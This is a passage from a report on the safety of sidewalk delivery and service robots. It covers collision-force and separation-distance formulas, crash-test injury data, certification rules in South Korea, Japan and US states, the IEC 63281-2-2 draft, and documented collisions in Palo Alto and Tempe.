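The speed in the formula is the relative speed of robot and person, so someone who walks at 1.6 m/s into a robot that has already stopped hits it at about seven times the permitted speed. A softer robot would reduce the force of that collision, but better brakes would not. To keep the force below 260 N at 1.5 m/s, the 35 kg robot would need a springy bumper that compresses by about 20 cm, or a crushable one that compresses by about 10 cm at constant force. Without a bumper, the robot could weigh at most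 half a kilogram and stay below that force.

Some robots in public places move slowly enough that they could meet these limits. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests in Germany of a litter-picking robot in a park, a sweeping robot in a pedestrian underpass and a talking robot in a library. The park robot had a target speed of 0.3 m/s, and the library robot stayed attached to its charger.

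DGUV tells makers to measure the forces if they have no reliable experience with similar contacts. The tester fixes a force gauge in place, with a spring as stiff as the body region, and lets the robot hit it. A fixed gauge can't recoil as a leg would, so the measured force is higher than the formula predicts for a free leg. At 0.22 m/s, the 35 kg robot would hit the gauge with about 315 N and fail. It would pass only at 0.18 m/s or less.

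Measured forces also vary from one impact to the next. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts by a robot arm at 0.4 m/s, with an average force of 98 N and a spread of 44 N. The average is well below the clamping limit of 140 N, but with that much spread, some impacts may have exceeded it.

### Stopping before contact

Since a bump at walking pace breaks the contact limits, a faster robot has to avoid the bump. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance falls below the protective separation distance. For constant speeds, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 comes down to

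S = H × (R + B) + V × R + D + M

H is the person's approach speed, V is the robot's speed, R is the robot's reaction time, B is its braking time and D is its braking distance. M is a margin for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 m/s towards a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.2 s and brakes in 0.6 s, and the margin is 0.3 m.

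- The pedestrian walks 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 m before the robot is at rest.
- The robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m while it reacts.
- It travels another 0.45 m while it brakes.
- With the margin of 0.30 m, the total is 2.33 m.

The pedestrian's own movement accounts for more than half of the distance, and the maker can reduce that part only by making the robot react and brake faster.

In its simple form, this distance is unworkable on a 2 m sidewalk. A robot 0.6 m wide would need a clear zone about 5.3 m across, so every passing pedestrian would stop it. The robot can shrink the zone by slowing down. If it keeps to one edge and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide keeps to the other, the gap between them is 0.9 m, and the formula allows the robot about 0.3 m/s. Even at very low speed it needs about 0.6 m of clearance, because the person may move during the reaction time. In the underpass tests, the sweeping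 robot left about 60 cm between itself and the wall each time it turned. With the same reaction time and margin, anyone in that gap would have been too close for the robot to move at all.

The formula is for a person who walks straight at the robot, but most people walk past it. A maker could therefore monitor only a strip ahead of the robot, just wide enough for it to pass through, so that it can keep its speed on a narrow sidewalk. However, a pedestrian who steps half a metre sideways to avoid a puddle can enter the strip within a third of a second, and the robot needs 0.8 s to stop.

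Once the robot stops, it also no longer maintains its separation from people. In the head-on example, it stops 0.3 m from the pedestrian, who may be looking at a phone and walk into it. Zanella and colleagues also ask what a stationary robot can do to remain safe if a person runs into it.

### How crash tests measure injury

Crash-test researchers usually grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), where level 1 is minor, level 2 moderate and level 3 serious. A broken shin bone is typically level 2. Researchers often report the probability of an injury at or above a given level; for example, "AIS3+" means a serious injury or worse. In car tests, a 5% probability of AIS3+ gets the best rating, and Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, accepts at most 20%.

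For the head, the usual measure is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). Accelerometers in the dummy's head record the impact, and the analyst calculates

HIC = T × a^2.5

where a is the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over an interval of T seconds. The result is the highest value for any interval within the permitted length, which is 15 milliseconds in the tests described here. A steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 420. Because of the exponent, twice the acceleration for the same time gives a value nearly six times as high. Other sensors measure the forces in the neck and shin and how far the chest caves in.

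The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) was designed for heads that hit something hard in a straight line. It does not measure rotation, which can also injure the brain.

### Tests at 80 to 200 kg

In some early mobile robot tests, masses of 80, 100 and 200 kg hit dummies representing children aged six and ten at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s. The head, neck and chest readings indicated a low probability of even level 1 and 2 injuries.

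Fujikawa, Kubota and colleagues measured collisions between mobile robots and a six-year-old dummy in *Estimating child collision injury based on automotive accident data* (2013), and advised manufacturers to consider head injuries before putting robots among children. Many robots would hit a six-year-old in the chest or hips first, but the same bumper may be level with a smaller child's face.

### Tests with a three-year-old dummy

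Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, tested a smaller child size and a higher speed. At a Swiss crash-test centre, they used a rail to drive a mobility device into dummies standing on concrete. The device weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. The child dummy was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy was 1.8 m tall and weighed 81.5 kg, representing an average American man. A flat nylon plate on the front of the device struck the child's head, chest or legs, or the adult's lower legs.

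The tests used speeds of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest is the relative speed when a sidewalk robot moving at 1.5 m/s meets a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg: HIC | 10 | 44 | 549 |
| Child's chest, 133 kg: probability of serious injury | not significant | not significant | 51% |
| Child's chest, 60 kg: probability of serious injury | not significant | not significant | 32% |
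| Adult's shin, 133 kg: probability of fracture | 8% | 15% | 33% |

At 3.1 m/s, the estimated probability of a serious injury was 14% for the child's head and 20% for the neck. The head injury criterion (HIC) rose twelvefold between 1.5 and 3.1 m/s, while the speed only roughly doubled. This steep rise largely reconciles these tests with the earlier ones. Both sets of tests found low readings for children's heads and chests up to about 1.7 m/s, and the earlier researchers did not test at higher speeds.

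The injury percentages are less certain than the measurements. Researchers have little data on injured children, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled adult injury curves down to the child dummy and chose the conversion that gave the highest risks. The plate pushed the dummy's chest in by 27.6 mm, and they describe the injury risk they derived from that as conservative compared with the reference values for child dummies. For the head, they treat a HIC of 500 as a 5% risk and 549 as a 14% risk, an odd jump that probably comes from using different methods for the two figures. A serious injury at 3.1 m/s is clearly possible, but the chest risk of about 50% is a cautious estimate and may be too high.

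Paez-Granados and Billard estimate a 15% risk of a broken shin at a relative speed of 1.5 m/s. They write in their summary that impact risks fall below 5% under that speed, but that figure applies to serious injuries. They add that women over 70 have 1.89 times the risk of a fracture, which would raise the 15% to about 28%. An average male dummy is a poor stand-in for the people a delivery robot meets, and they could not get a female one with the right sensors.

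### Falls, weight and padding

The fall after the impact may do more harm than the impact itself. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and 1 of 3 with the adult, the dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough in the fall to probably cause a serious injury. The robot's speed made little difference, which makes sense because a head that drops one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 m/s, faster than any of the robot impacts. Some falls were harmless because the dummy folded up and landed on its shoulder.

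These trials can't predict how often a collision would cause a fall, because a dummy doesn't step back, grab a railing or put out its hands. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming may only stumble, while an 85-year-old hit from behind may fall. This gap matters because robots have already knocked pedestrians down in the United States.

Paez-Granados and Billard also simulated head impacts over a wider range of speeds, masses and materials. In the simulation, the risk to a child's head hardly changed with the robot's mass above 20 kg, because the contact formula uses the reduced mass of the head and the robot. For the child dummy's 2.7 kg head, the reduced mass is about 2.4 kg with a 20 kg robot and 2.7 kg with a 200 kg robot. Only robots below about 10 kg were much safer. A rule that pairs mass with speed, like the chart in IEC 63281-2-2, would therefore do little to protect children's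 heads by limiting a robot to 50 kg instead of 100 kg. The robot's mass matters more when it hits a shin, which has most of the body's mass behind it, or when it tips over onto a child.

Speed had the largest effect in the simulation. For children aged 3 to 12, the probability of a skull fracture reached 5% at a relative speed of 1.41 m/s. A child under 18 kg could suffer a concussion with the robot moving at only 0.15 m/s, apparently because the simulation includes a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. The robot's own speed hardly matters in such a collision, and a child who runs into a parked robot is in much the same danger as one who runs into any other fixed object, such as a lamp post.

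A softer surface was the other effective measure. Covering the robot in playground-style rubber cut the peak acceleration by up to 82% and the HIC by up to 93%, while a carbon-fibre shell raised the level of injury by about 15%. The experiments covered only nylon, so the figures for other materials depend on the model, though they agree with earlier work on playground surfaces. A rubber front is also cheap and still works when the software fails.

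### Pain limits and injury limits

For a 60 kg robot, the pain-based speed limit for contact with an adult's lower leg is 0.18 m/s. The crash tests found no significant risk of serious injury to a small child's chest at 1.0 m/s, more than five times that speed. The figures differ partly because one is for a leg and the other for a chest, but mainly because the first method is meant to prevent pain and the second serious injury.

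A factory robot arm may bump the same worker many times in a shift, and an employer can't expect anyone to put up with being hurt each time. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* summarises the rule in ISO/TS 15066: unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and no injury is acceptable, however slight. Car designers can't make a crash painless, so they try to keep the occupants alive and accept a small probability of serious injury in an event that most people hope never to experience.

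Pain is also hard to base a standard on, because it varies from person to person and can't be measured in a dummy. KAN (2014), the German commission on occupational safety and standards, argued that categories of injury severity should be based on the mechanical load that causes pain, not on the pain itself. But Zanella and colleagues note that researchers have hardly any data on mild injuries in living people, because most injury thresholds come from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents. Since pain begins before injury does, a pain limit is a cautious substitute for the missing data.

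The factory limits are cautious only for people like the volunteers in the Mainz study. The study included no children, and a healthy adult's pain threshold is a poor guide to the force that bruises someone on blood thinners or breaks a brittle bone. Calling the factory limits safe for everyone in a public space would require new measurements.

There is a good argument for using pain limits in public anyway. A worker is paid, trained and insured, while a bystander gets nothing from the robot and never agreed to be near it, so it seems wrong to protect the bystander less. But the limit of 0.22 m/s would rule out nearly every delivery robot, and it would also rule out bicycles, pushchairs and shopping trolleys if it applied to them. People already accept some risk of painful bumps on a sidewalk because such bumps are rare and seldom serious.

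A public space therefore needs both limits, for different kinds of contact. The pain limit should apply where the maker expects the robot to touch people, such as when it edges through a crowd or boards a full lift, but its values should be measured on a wider range of people. Collisions that happen only when something has gone wrong should be held to an injury limit, so that if the protective stop fails, the impact is still unlikely to break a bone or injure a head. The designer should set the injury limit for a small child's head and an old woman's shin, since the robot will encounter both children and old people.

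By that standard, 1.5 m/s is too fast for a robot with a hard front near people. Hitting a standing adult at that speed carries a 15% chance of breaking their shin, and if a child is walking towards the robot, the relative speed is well above the level at which skull fractures become a concern. The same robot would be much easier to defend if it had a thick rubber front and slowed to 0.5 m/s whenever someone was within a few metres, though a collision would still hurt.

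Neither kind of limit deals properly with falls. DGUV says that a robot must not knock a worker over, but doesn't say how much force would do so. Dummy tests can't determine that force because a dummy can't react to keep its balance. Researchers could push volunteers in safety harnesses and record who loses their balance, but people in their eighties with weak bones, for whom falls are most dangerous, are the hardest to recruit.

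## Safety certificates for delivery robots on sidewalks

A delivery robot moving at walking pace can break a pedestrian's shin if it fails to stop, so governments have to decide what a company must show before it puts one on a sidewalk. In South Korea the robot has to pass 16 tests. In Japan the operator notifies the authorities. Idaho and Florida, like most US states with a law on the subject, cap the robot's speed or weight and leave any testing to the company. Toronto has banned the robots.

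The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products, has also drafted a standard for these machines, IEC 63281-2-2. It covers the autonomous cargo carriers that the draft revision of ISO 13482 leaves out.

### South Korea's 16 tests

Until 17 November 2023, companies could run robots on South Korean sidewalks only in limited areas, under temporary exemptions. An amendment to the Intelligent Robots Act that took effect that day requires robots to have an operating safety certificate and gives certified robots the legal status of pedestrians.

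Article 40-2 of the Act creates the certificate, Article 40-3 allows it to be revoked, and Article 40-4 makes insurance compulsory. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) is responsible for the Act. The detailed procedures and standards are in a separate ministry notice, No. 2025-021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notification of Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*.

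The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA) examines the robots, but it also exists to help the industry grow, so it has some interest in seeing robots pass. A commercial laboratory that the maker pays has a similar conflict of interest.

A robot must pass all 16 tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* lists tests for speed control, emergency stopping, obstacle detection, crossing at crosswalks, staying inside the operating zone, and control devices. *Delivery quickly despite hill obstacles*, a television report that the manufacturer ROBOTIS reposted, adds staying upright on a slope and responding to a loss of communication.

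Some of these tests resemble ordinary machinery tests and give much the same result when repeated. An examiner can check speed with a stopwatch and stability with a ramp. The results of obstacle detection and crosswalk tests, however, depend on which obstacles and what traffic the examiner chooses. A robot that stops for an adult dummy in the middle of its path may still miss a child crouching beside a parked scooter.

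The scheme also limits the robot's size and speed. The maximum is 500 kg including the load, and 80 cm in width. The speed limit is between 5 and 15 km/h depending on weight, according to GCA Global's *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery, patrol, and other new* (2023). If the lowest limit applies to the heaviest robots, the classes come out at similar kinetic energies:

- 500 kg at 5 km/h: about 480 joules
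- 132.5 kg at 10 km/h: about 510 joules
- 66 kg at 15 km/h: about 570 joules.

Limiting all robots to the same kinetic energy lets lighter ones travel faster. For robots this heavy, the danger to a small child's head depends far more on speed than on mass, so the lightest of the three would be the most dangerous. Its speed of 15 km/h (4.2 m/s) is well above the highest speed in the crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard.

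Six robots had passed safety certification by August 2024, with an average maximum weight of about 94 kg (Song, 2024, *Avoiding Obstacles and Slowing Down with 'AI Eyes'*). The first were Newbility's Newbie and ROBOTIS's GAEMI, a 66 kg robot that stands 73 cm tall. Hyundai's MobED Pro followed in June 2026, bringing the total to at least seven.

### Conditions on a certificate

KIRIA certified Hyundai's MobED Pro even though the robot had not demonstrated every capability. *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) lists the specifications Hyundai registered: a width of 75 cm, a maximum weight of 132.5 kg and a top speed of 10 km/h. The robot may climb slopes of up to 10 degrees, at no more than 5.86 km/h. Its remote control works only over short-range radio, so the operator has to stay within sight of the robot.

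Hyundai applied without the crosswalk test, so KIRIA barred the robot from crosswalks. This rule is sensible because the certificate covers only what the maker has demonstrated, and the robot can still work in parks, campuses and factory sites while Hyundai decides whether to take the test. Crossings deserve extra caution, as a delivery robot's red-light crash in Tallinn illustrates.

MobED Pro's speed of 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) is harder to defend. The robot has almost the same mass as the loaded device in the Swiss crash tests, and its speed is only slightly below that of the fastest test impact, which could seriously injure a small child. A child walking towards the robot at 0.3 m/s would make up the difference. The robot would presumably slow down near people, but the child's safety would then depend on the robot detecting the child, and a speed limit was supposed to make detection less critical.

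### What a Korean pass shows about a new street

A certified robot may use sidewalks throughout South Korea. KIRIA can withhold permission for a kind of place, such as crosswalks, but the certificate covers either all crosswalks or none. The test course is a non-random sample of the country's streets.

Song's account of a delivery in Seoul shows how staff can supply knowledge that a robot lacks. The delivery robot, GAEMI, stopped on an empty stretch of sidewalk beside a car park entrance. ROBOTIS staff had inspected the area beforehand and recorded its car park entrances and ramps, so the robot checked for cars there whether or not any were visible. It also crossed several crosswalks without traffic lights, and carried a flag so that drivers could see it.

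This local survey, which the maker carries out itself, probably does as much for safety on that street as any of the 16 tests. The operating zone test checks that the robot stays inside the area its maker has drawn, but not whether the maker has surveyed that area properly.

An accident record could fill the gap in principle. A police official told Song that there had been no accidents since trials began in 2019, and GAEMI had made more than 2,400 deliveries between May and early July 2024 without one. But zero accidents in 2,400 deliveries shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 800. A city with 1,000 robot deliveries a day could have an accident every day without contradicting that record. The deliveries were also mostly in one district, so they are weak evidence of the risk in a steeper or more crowded one.

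Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, describes a fleet of more than 20 robots that the food delivery company Woowa Brothers runs in Gangnam, Seoul. The robots drive more than 7,000 km a month, up from 56 km at the launch in February 2025. The headline is wrong, because the company measured the share of distance the robots covered without human help, not the share of journeys. On a 2 km trip, the other 0.8% is 16 m, roughly the width of a large road, so a robot could need a human at one crossing on every trip and still score 99.2%.

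The change in how people supervise the robots matters more for safety. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at first, because operators no longer have to watch each robot continuously. The monitoring system assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. In normal conditions the workload is light. If people drive 56 km a month at 5 km/h, they drive for about 11 of roughly 420 operating hours.

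Relying on one operator to help 20 robots has two weaknesses. Snow or a mobile network fault could make all 20 call for help at once, and a test in which one robot loses its connection doesn't show how the operator would cope with that. The more serious weakness is that a robot can call for help only if it detects a problem, so it won't call if it has mistaken a toddler for a bag.

At a seminar in Seoul on 27 November 2026, KIRIA team leader Kim Jun acknowledged the certificate's limits, arguing that certifying a product as safe does not settle whether it is safe in use (이, 2026, *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*). Members of the National Assembly had introduced five robot bills since June. Two would rewrite the Intelligent Robots Act and focus on the product. Two others, under the land and transport ministry, focus on the safety of the spaces where robots operate, which is much closer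 to the problem of untested streets. The fifth covers "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines.

### When the software changes

Woowa Brothers' robot Dilly received its certificate on 26 July 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. Since the service began, the company has updated the robot's navigation maps with data from daily deliveries, including data on roadworks. The head of its robotics laboratory told the Korea Times that the company had also gradually transferred decisions from people to the system. The robot in use in December 2026 therefore makes decisions that a person would have made soon after the certification test.

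The ministry's original proposal, described in TBT WTO Indonesia's *Public Notice on Enactment Proposal for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*, included follow-up management after certification, and the Act allows for revocation, but neither specifies which updates to a robot need a new test. At the November seminar, Kim said that certifying every change would be a very heavy burden on companies. He wanted a distinction between minor and major changes, so that customers could also benefit from improved robots.

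His argument about the burden is a good one, because a company that had to repeat 16 tests for each software correction would save corrections up, and its robots would run with known faults for longer. But it isn't easy to say which changes are minor. Suppose builders fence off a car park entrance and a map update deletes it. A week later the fence is gone and cars are using the entrance again, but the robot no longer stops there, even though its program is identical and most definitions would class a map correction as minor.

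One workable rule would be to require new tests only when an update changes a safety function. A maker that changed how the robot detects people, its braking or its speed limit would have to repeat the relevant tests, while a new route or voice message would only need to be recorded. This works well if a separate scanner stops the robot whatever the navigation software does, but badly if a single trained program both recognises people and chooses the route, because then almost every update affects a safety function.

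The Korean tests were designed for robots with wheels and don't fit legged robots, whose posture and points of contact with the ground keep changing (방, 2026, *마음AI, 4족보행 로봇 보행자도로 순찰 규제특례 심의*). Maum.AI has therefore applied for an exemption to run six four-legged patrol robots on riverside paths and in parks in Cheonan. A ministry committee considered the application on 13 October 2026. The trial is meant to examine hazards such as tipping, slipping and touching people while walking.

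Maum.AI also plans to train its AI models on data from the trial, so that what one robot encounters improves the others. This is a reasonable approach, but the accident record at the end of the trial will cover successive versions of the robot, and the last version will have the shortest record.

### Japan: notification without a state test

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and since April 2023 companies have been able to run remotely operated small vehicles on sidewalks. These vehicles can be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, with a top speed of 6 km/h, and must have an emergency stop device. The operator doesn't need a permit but must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police.

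A company that wants to test a robot outside this class on a public road still needs a road-use permit, according to Kagoshima Prefectural Police's circular to police stations, *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いについて* (2023). Larger or faster robots therefore get more official attention than small, slow ones.

NEDO's *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024), an official guide for companies that want to use delivery robots, gives three reasons for the government to keep the procedure light: more parcels, too few delivery workers, and people who have difficulty getting to the shops.

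In Japan, the industry does most of the technical testing. The Robot Delivery Association, whose members include robot makers and delivery companies, has written a safety standard and assesses robots against it. In Korea, a public institute does a comparable job under an Act of parliament. The Japanese arrangement can adapt faster, but the companies that write the standard also have to meet it.

In Japan, much of the protection for pedestrians comes from the speed limit of 6 km/h (1.7 m/s). At that speed, a 100 kg robot has about 140 joules of kinetic energy, little more than a quarter of MobED Pro's at full speed. The impact itself would probably not seriously injure a child who is standing still, though the fall might. But if the child is walking towards the robot, their relative speed is above 3 m/s.

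The operator also has to state in the notification where the robot will run, which a Korean certificate does not show. The police can then object that a particular street has a school on it. But the form does not show how well the robot detects children, and there is no state test to repeat if the operator later updates the software.

### Weight and speed caps in the United States

US state laws call these machines personal delivery devices, and most treat them like a new kind of bicycle. Idaho and Florida allow speeds up to 16 km/h, according to Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young in Policy Options. Idaho also limits the robot's weight to 80 pounds (36 kg) without cargo. Pennsylvania allows 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and about 19 km/h in pedestrian areas.

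At these limits the Idaho robot has about 360 joules of kinetic energy and the Pennsylvania robot about 3,600. Both states were regulating the same activity, so at least one of them didn't base its limits on injury data. Robots in service are usually well below either limit. MacGregor and Young put the usual maximum at 45 kg and 7 km/h for robots from makers such as Starship and Kiwibot, and they expect bigger and faster models.

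| Place | Before the robot may run | Size and mass | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16 tests by KIRIA | 500 kg with load, 80 cm wide | 5 to 15 km/h, by weight |
| Japan | Notification to the prefecture | 120 × 70 × 120 cm | 6 km/h |
| Idaho | No state test | 36 kg without cargo | 16 km/h |
| Pennsylvania | No state test | 250 kg without cargo | 19 km/h in pedestrian areas |

A cap has an advantage over a test because it applies on every street, including those nobody has thought about, and after every software update, since a 36 kg robot's weight doesn't change. ISO 12100 follows the same logic, putting a lighter and slower design ahead of any safeguard. But these caps are too loose to protect pedestrians on their own. At 16 km/h (4.5 m/s), a robot can hit someone faster than in any of the Swiss crash tests, so the pedestrian depends on the robot's sensors, and these laws don't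 require independent testing of those sensors.

Complying with a cap therefore does not show how the robot behaves on an unfamiliar street. A company could also replace all the software that recognises people and still comply.

Toronto's council banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021, after its accessibility advisory committee raised safety concerns, and Ottawa restricted them soon afterwards. Tiny Mile, a Toronto company, had planned to run 200 robots by 2023. A ban fully protects pedestrians from the robots, but the city then gathers no evidence about whether a slower or softer robot would have been acceptable.

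### Has IEC published its standard?

IEC 63281-2-2 could give these governments a common test. The draft that went to national committees for a vote, IEC's *E-transporters* (2025), covers electric cargo carriers that drive themselves on public roads and in places such as shopping centres and airports, including when a remote operator takes over. It excludes carriers that load or unload themselves, so a humanoid that walks to the door and hands over a parcel would need another standard.

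The vote closed on 18 April 2025. IEC's project record *E-Transporters* shows that the draft was approved on 23 May 2025 to go forward as a final draft, with the next step planned for 27 February 2026. VDE's *Safety requirements and test methods for autonomous cargo e-transporters* (2025) gives 3 December 2025 as the deadline for objections to the 2025 text in Germany.

The European catalogue gave 18 August 2026 as the publication date for IEC 63281-2-2 and still marked it "Not Published" in May 2026. August has passed, but there is no clear evidence that IEC published the standard on schedule. The revision of ISO 13482 also had a planned date in a catalogue, which it seems to have missed. A buyer who sees IEC 63281-2-2 on a data sheet should ask whether the maker means the published standard or the 2025 draft, since the final text may differ.

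### The maker draws the operational design domain

Under the IEC draft, the manufacturer specifies the robot's operational design domain. A person may drive the robot remotely outside that domain. One clause covers the factors to consider, how the domain relates to test scenarios, and how to apply it.

An annex divides the domain into three groups: scenery, which includes the geometry of roads, junctions, crossings and automatic doors; environmental conditions; and dynamic elements, which are the things that move. Scenery takes up about seven pages, environmental conditions about four and dynamic elements about two. Page counts are crude evidence, but the proportions fit the difficulty of specifying things that move. An engineer can draw the shape of a junction but has no comparable way to draw a school class out walking.

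A completed list of this kind describes the robot's domain much better than a phrase like "urban sidewalks". A city could compare the list with its own streets and see, for instance, that the domain has no tram crossings while the proposed route has two. The list is the most useful part of the draft for anyone deciding about an untested street.

A pass under the draft would still be weak evidence of how a robot would behave on streets that match the description but differ in some way it omits. For example, two crossings can have the same width, lights and traffic, but at one of them a hedge hides children until they step off the kerb. If the list has no entry for hedges, both crossings are inside the domain. The maker also has a commercial reason to draw the domain widely, since it can't sell deliveries on streets outside it.

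### How mass and speed set the required reliability

The draft connects the energy of a collision to how reliably the robot must avoid it. A chart groups combinations of speed and total mass by level of injury. The designer then considers the probability of a collision. A table gives the required functional safety level for each level of kinetic energy, and the designer sets a required performance level for each collision avoidance function.

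Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so five times the speed means 25 times the energy. A 35 kg robot has about 49 joules of kinetic energy at 6 km/h and about 1,200 joules at 30 km/h, a speed the draft's introduction mentions for some cargo carriers. A maker that can't find a sufficiently reliable scanner can slow the robot down instead.

Under ISO 13849-1, the required level can depend on whether the designer pictures a healthy adult or an 80-year-old. With a table, two designers with the same robot at the same speed should get the same level. The committee that draws up the table still has to picture a pedestrian, so disagreement remains, but it happens once, in a document that people can criticise, instead of separately in each maker's files.

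Kinetic energy is an imperfect measure, however. A 100 kg robot at 1.5 m/s and a 25 kg robot at 3 m/s both have about 113 joules. Under the table alone, both would need equally reliable collision avoidance, although the faster one is far more dangerous to a child's head. The chart treats speed and mass separately, so it could correct for this if its boundaries depended more on speed than on mass for collisions with children.

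A smaller question is how well the robots must brake on wet sidewalks. The clause on braking performance has a heading for a dry stop but none for a wet one. A separate clause on sensing the travel surface may help if the robot can recognise a wet sidewalk and slow down.

### The clause on wrong decisions

Clause 11, "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", takes up less than one page of the 133-page draft, so it can't contain much of a test procedure. The tests of cables, batteries and vibration fill many more pages. The draft refers to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which has a clause on the same subject, and Clause 11 most likely gives the designer the same choice between making wrong decisions rarer and limiting the harm they do.

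This clause would have to cover a robot that drives into the road because it has misread a traffic light, even though its scanner, brakes and controller all work. The kinetic energy table doesn't solve that problem, because it governs how reliably the robot must avoid hitting a person. If a robot strays in front of a cyclist, it has little kinetic energy itself, and most of the energy in the collision comes from the cyclist.

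The draft also gives little guidance on software updates. Its clause on restriction and control of use has headings for training, upkeep of the surroundings and periodic inspection, but no heading in the document covers software changes. The draft refers makers to ISO 13849-1 and similar standards for safety-related controls, so a maker that changes a protective stop should have to repeat the checks in those standards. A maker that changes the software that decides when to cross the road might not have to, unless it has classed that decision as a safety function.

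### ISO 4448 and behaviour among pedestrians

ISO has a separate series, ISO 4448, on what it calls public-area mobile robots. It comes from the ISO committee for intelligent transport systems and treats the robots as a form of traffic. It covers how they should share sidewalks and kerbs with everyone else, such as where they wait and load and who gives way to whom, so a robot with excellent brakes could still do poorly by these measures.

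Korea's experience suggests that such rules are needed alongside a product test. Kim said that residents complain about certified and insured robots, and that nobody has settled whether a person or a robot should board a crowded lift first. Woowa Brothers is now working on deliveries inside apartment buildings, including by lift.

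## Pedestrians knocked down or blocked by robots: California and Arizona

Most US states with a delivery robot law leave testing to the company, so the public learns how these robots fail mainly when they hit or block someone. Three incidents are documented well enough to compare with ISO 13482. A security robot collided with a toddler in Palo Alto in 2016, a delivery robot reversed into a parking attendant in Tempe in 2023, and another delivery robot cut off a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood in 2025. The 2014 edition of the standard was current during all three, but it was voluntary, and none of the companies cited it when explaining what had happened.

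### The K5 security robot in Palo Alto

The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, is about 1.5 m tall and weighs 136 kg. Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, lists a video camera, thermal imaging, a laser range finder and radar among the robot's sensors. At its usual speed of about 1 mph (0.45 m/s), the K5 has roughly 14 joules of kinetic energy.

On 7 July 2016, a K5 on patrol at the Stanford Shopping Center collided with a 16-month-old boy. Both sides agree that he fell, scraped his leg and had some swelling.

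In the version Knightscope (2016) published six days later, the boy left his guardians and ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell.

The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept going. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) reports that it also ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, Teng says she saw the boy bump into the robot first, then stood in front of it and pushed to make it stop. Her account and the company's are therefore fairly close on the first contact and differ mainly on what the robot did once the boy was on the floor.

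Knightscope's evidence that the robot didn't run over the boy is that its sensors registered no vibration alert and its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle. But a toddler's foot is soft and only a few centimetres high, and Knightscope did not say whether rolling over one would trigger either response. The company's accounts also differ on when the robot stopped. In its written report, the robot stopped when the boy ran into it, while in the version KTVU reported, it had already stopped. The boy's swollen foot is slightly more consistent with a wheel running over it than with a fall, though a fall can also twist a foot.

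If Knightscope is right that the child ran into the robot, the same collision could have happened with a certified robot, because a protective stop can't prevent a child from doing that. A soft outer surface would have helped more.

If Teng is right, the robot failed to detect a low object close to its body. Knightscope claimed that its sensors worked from less than an inch away to over 300 feet, but they could still have had a blind area near the floor. A toddler lying face down is perhaps 15 cm thick, so a scanner sweeping a plane 20 cm above the ground would miss him. A certified robot could have the same blind area if its maker had tested it only with standing dummies. A pressure-sensitive skirt just above the floor would detect contact there.

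Knightscope also reported that the robot resumed its patrol once the guardians had picked up the boy and the path was clear. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on restart interlocks, which keep a machine from moving again until someone resets it. A patrol robot that needed a reset after every protective stop could hardly patrol, so a maker would probably reserve the interlock for collisions, and Knightscope said this robot's sensors registered no collision.

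### The reversing delivery robot in Tempe

The Tempe case has better evidence, because two security cameras recorded it. On the morning of 22 September 2023 Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, was working at a garage at Arizona State University. A food delivery robot made by Starship Technologies was crossing the garage entrance along the sidewalk. Van Buhler (2023), in *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, the campus police report, gives an officer's account and that of an analyst, Jeffrey Nix, who reviewed both videos. Together they describe three reversals:

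1. The robot moved forward about four feet, stopped abruptly and backed up to where it had started. A car was trying to enter the garage at the time.
2. The robot set off again, and Perez began to walk behind it. When she was almost directly behind, it reversed, hit her and knocked her onto her back. Van Buhler saw no car entering the garage, nor anything else in front of the robot.
3. The robot drove forward several feet and then reversed towards Perez, who was still on the ground. Nix wrote that it stopped before hitting her again.

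The robot then left, almost driving into the path of a car. Perez had back pain, a cut about 10 cm long near her left elbow and trouble walking.

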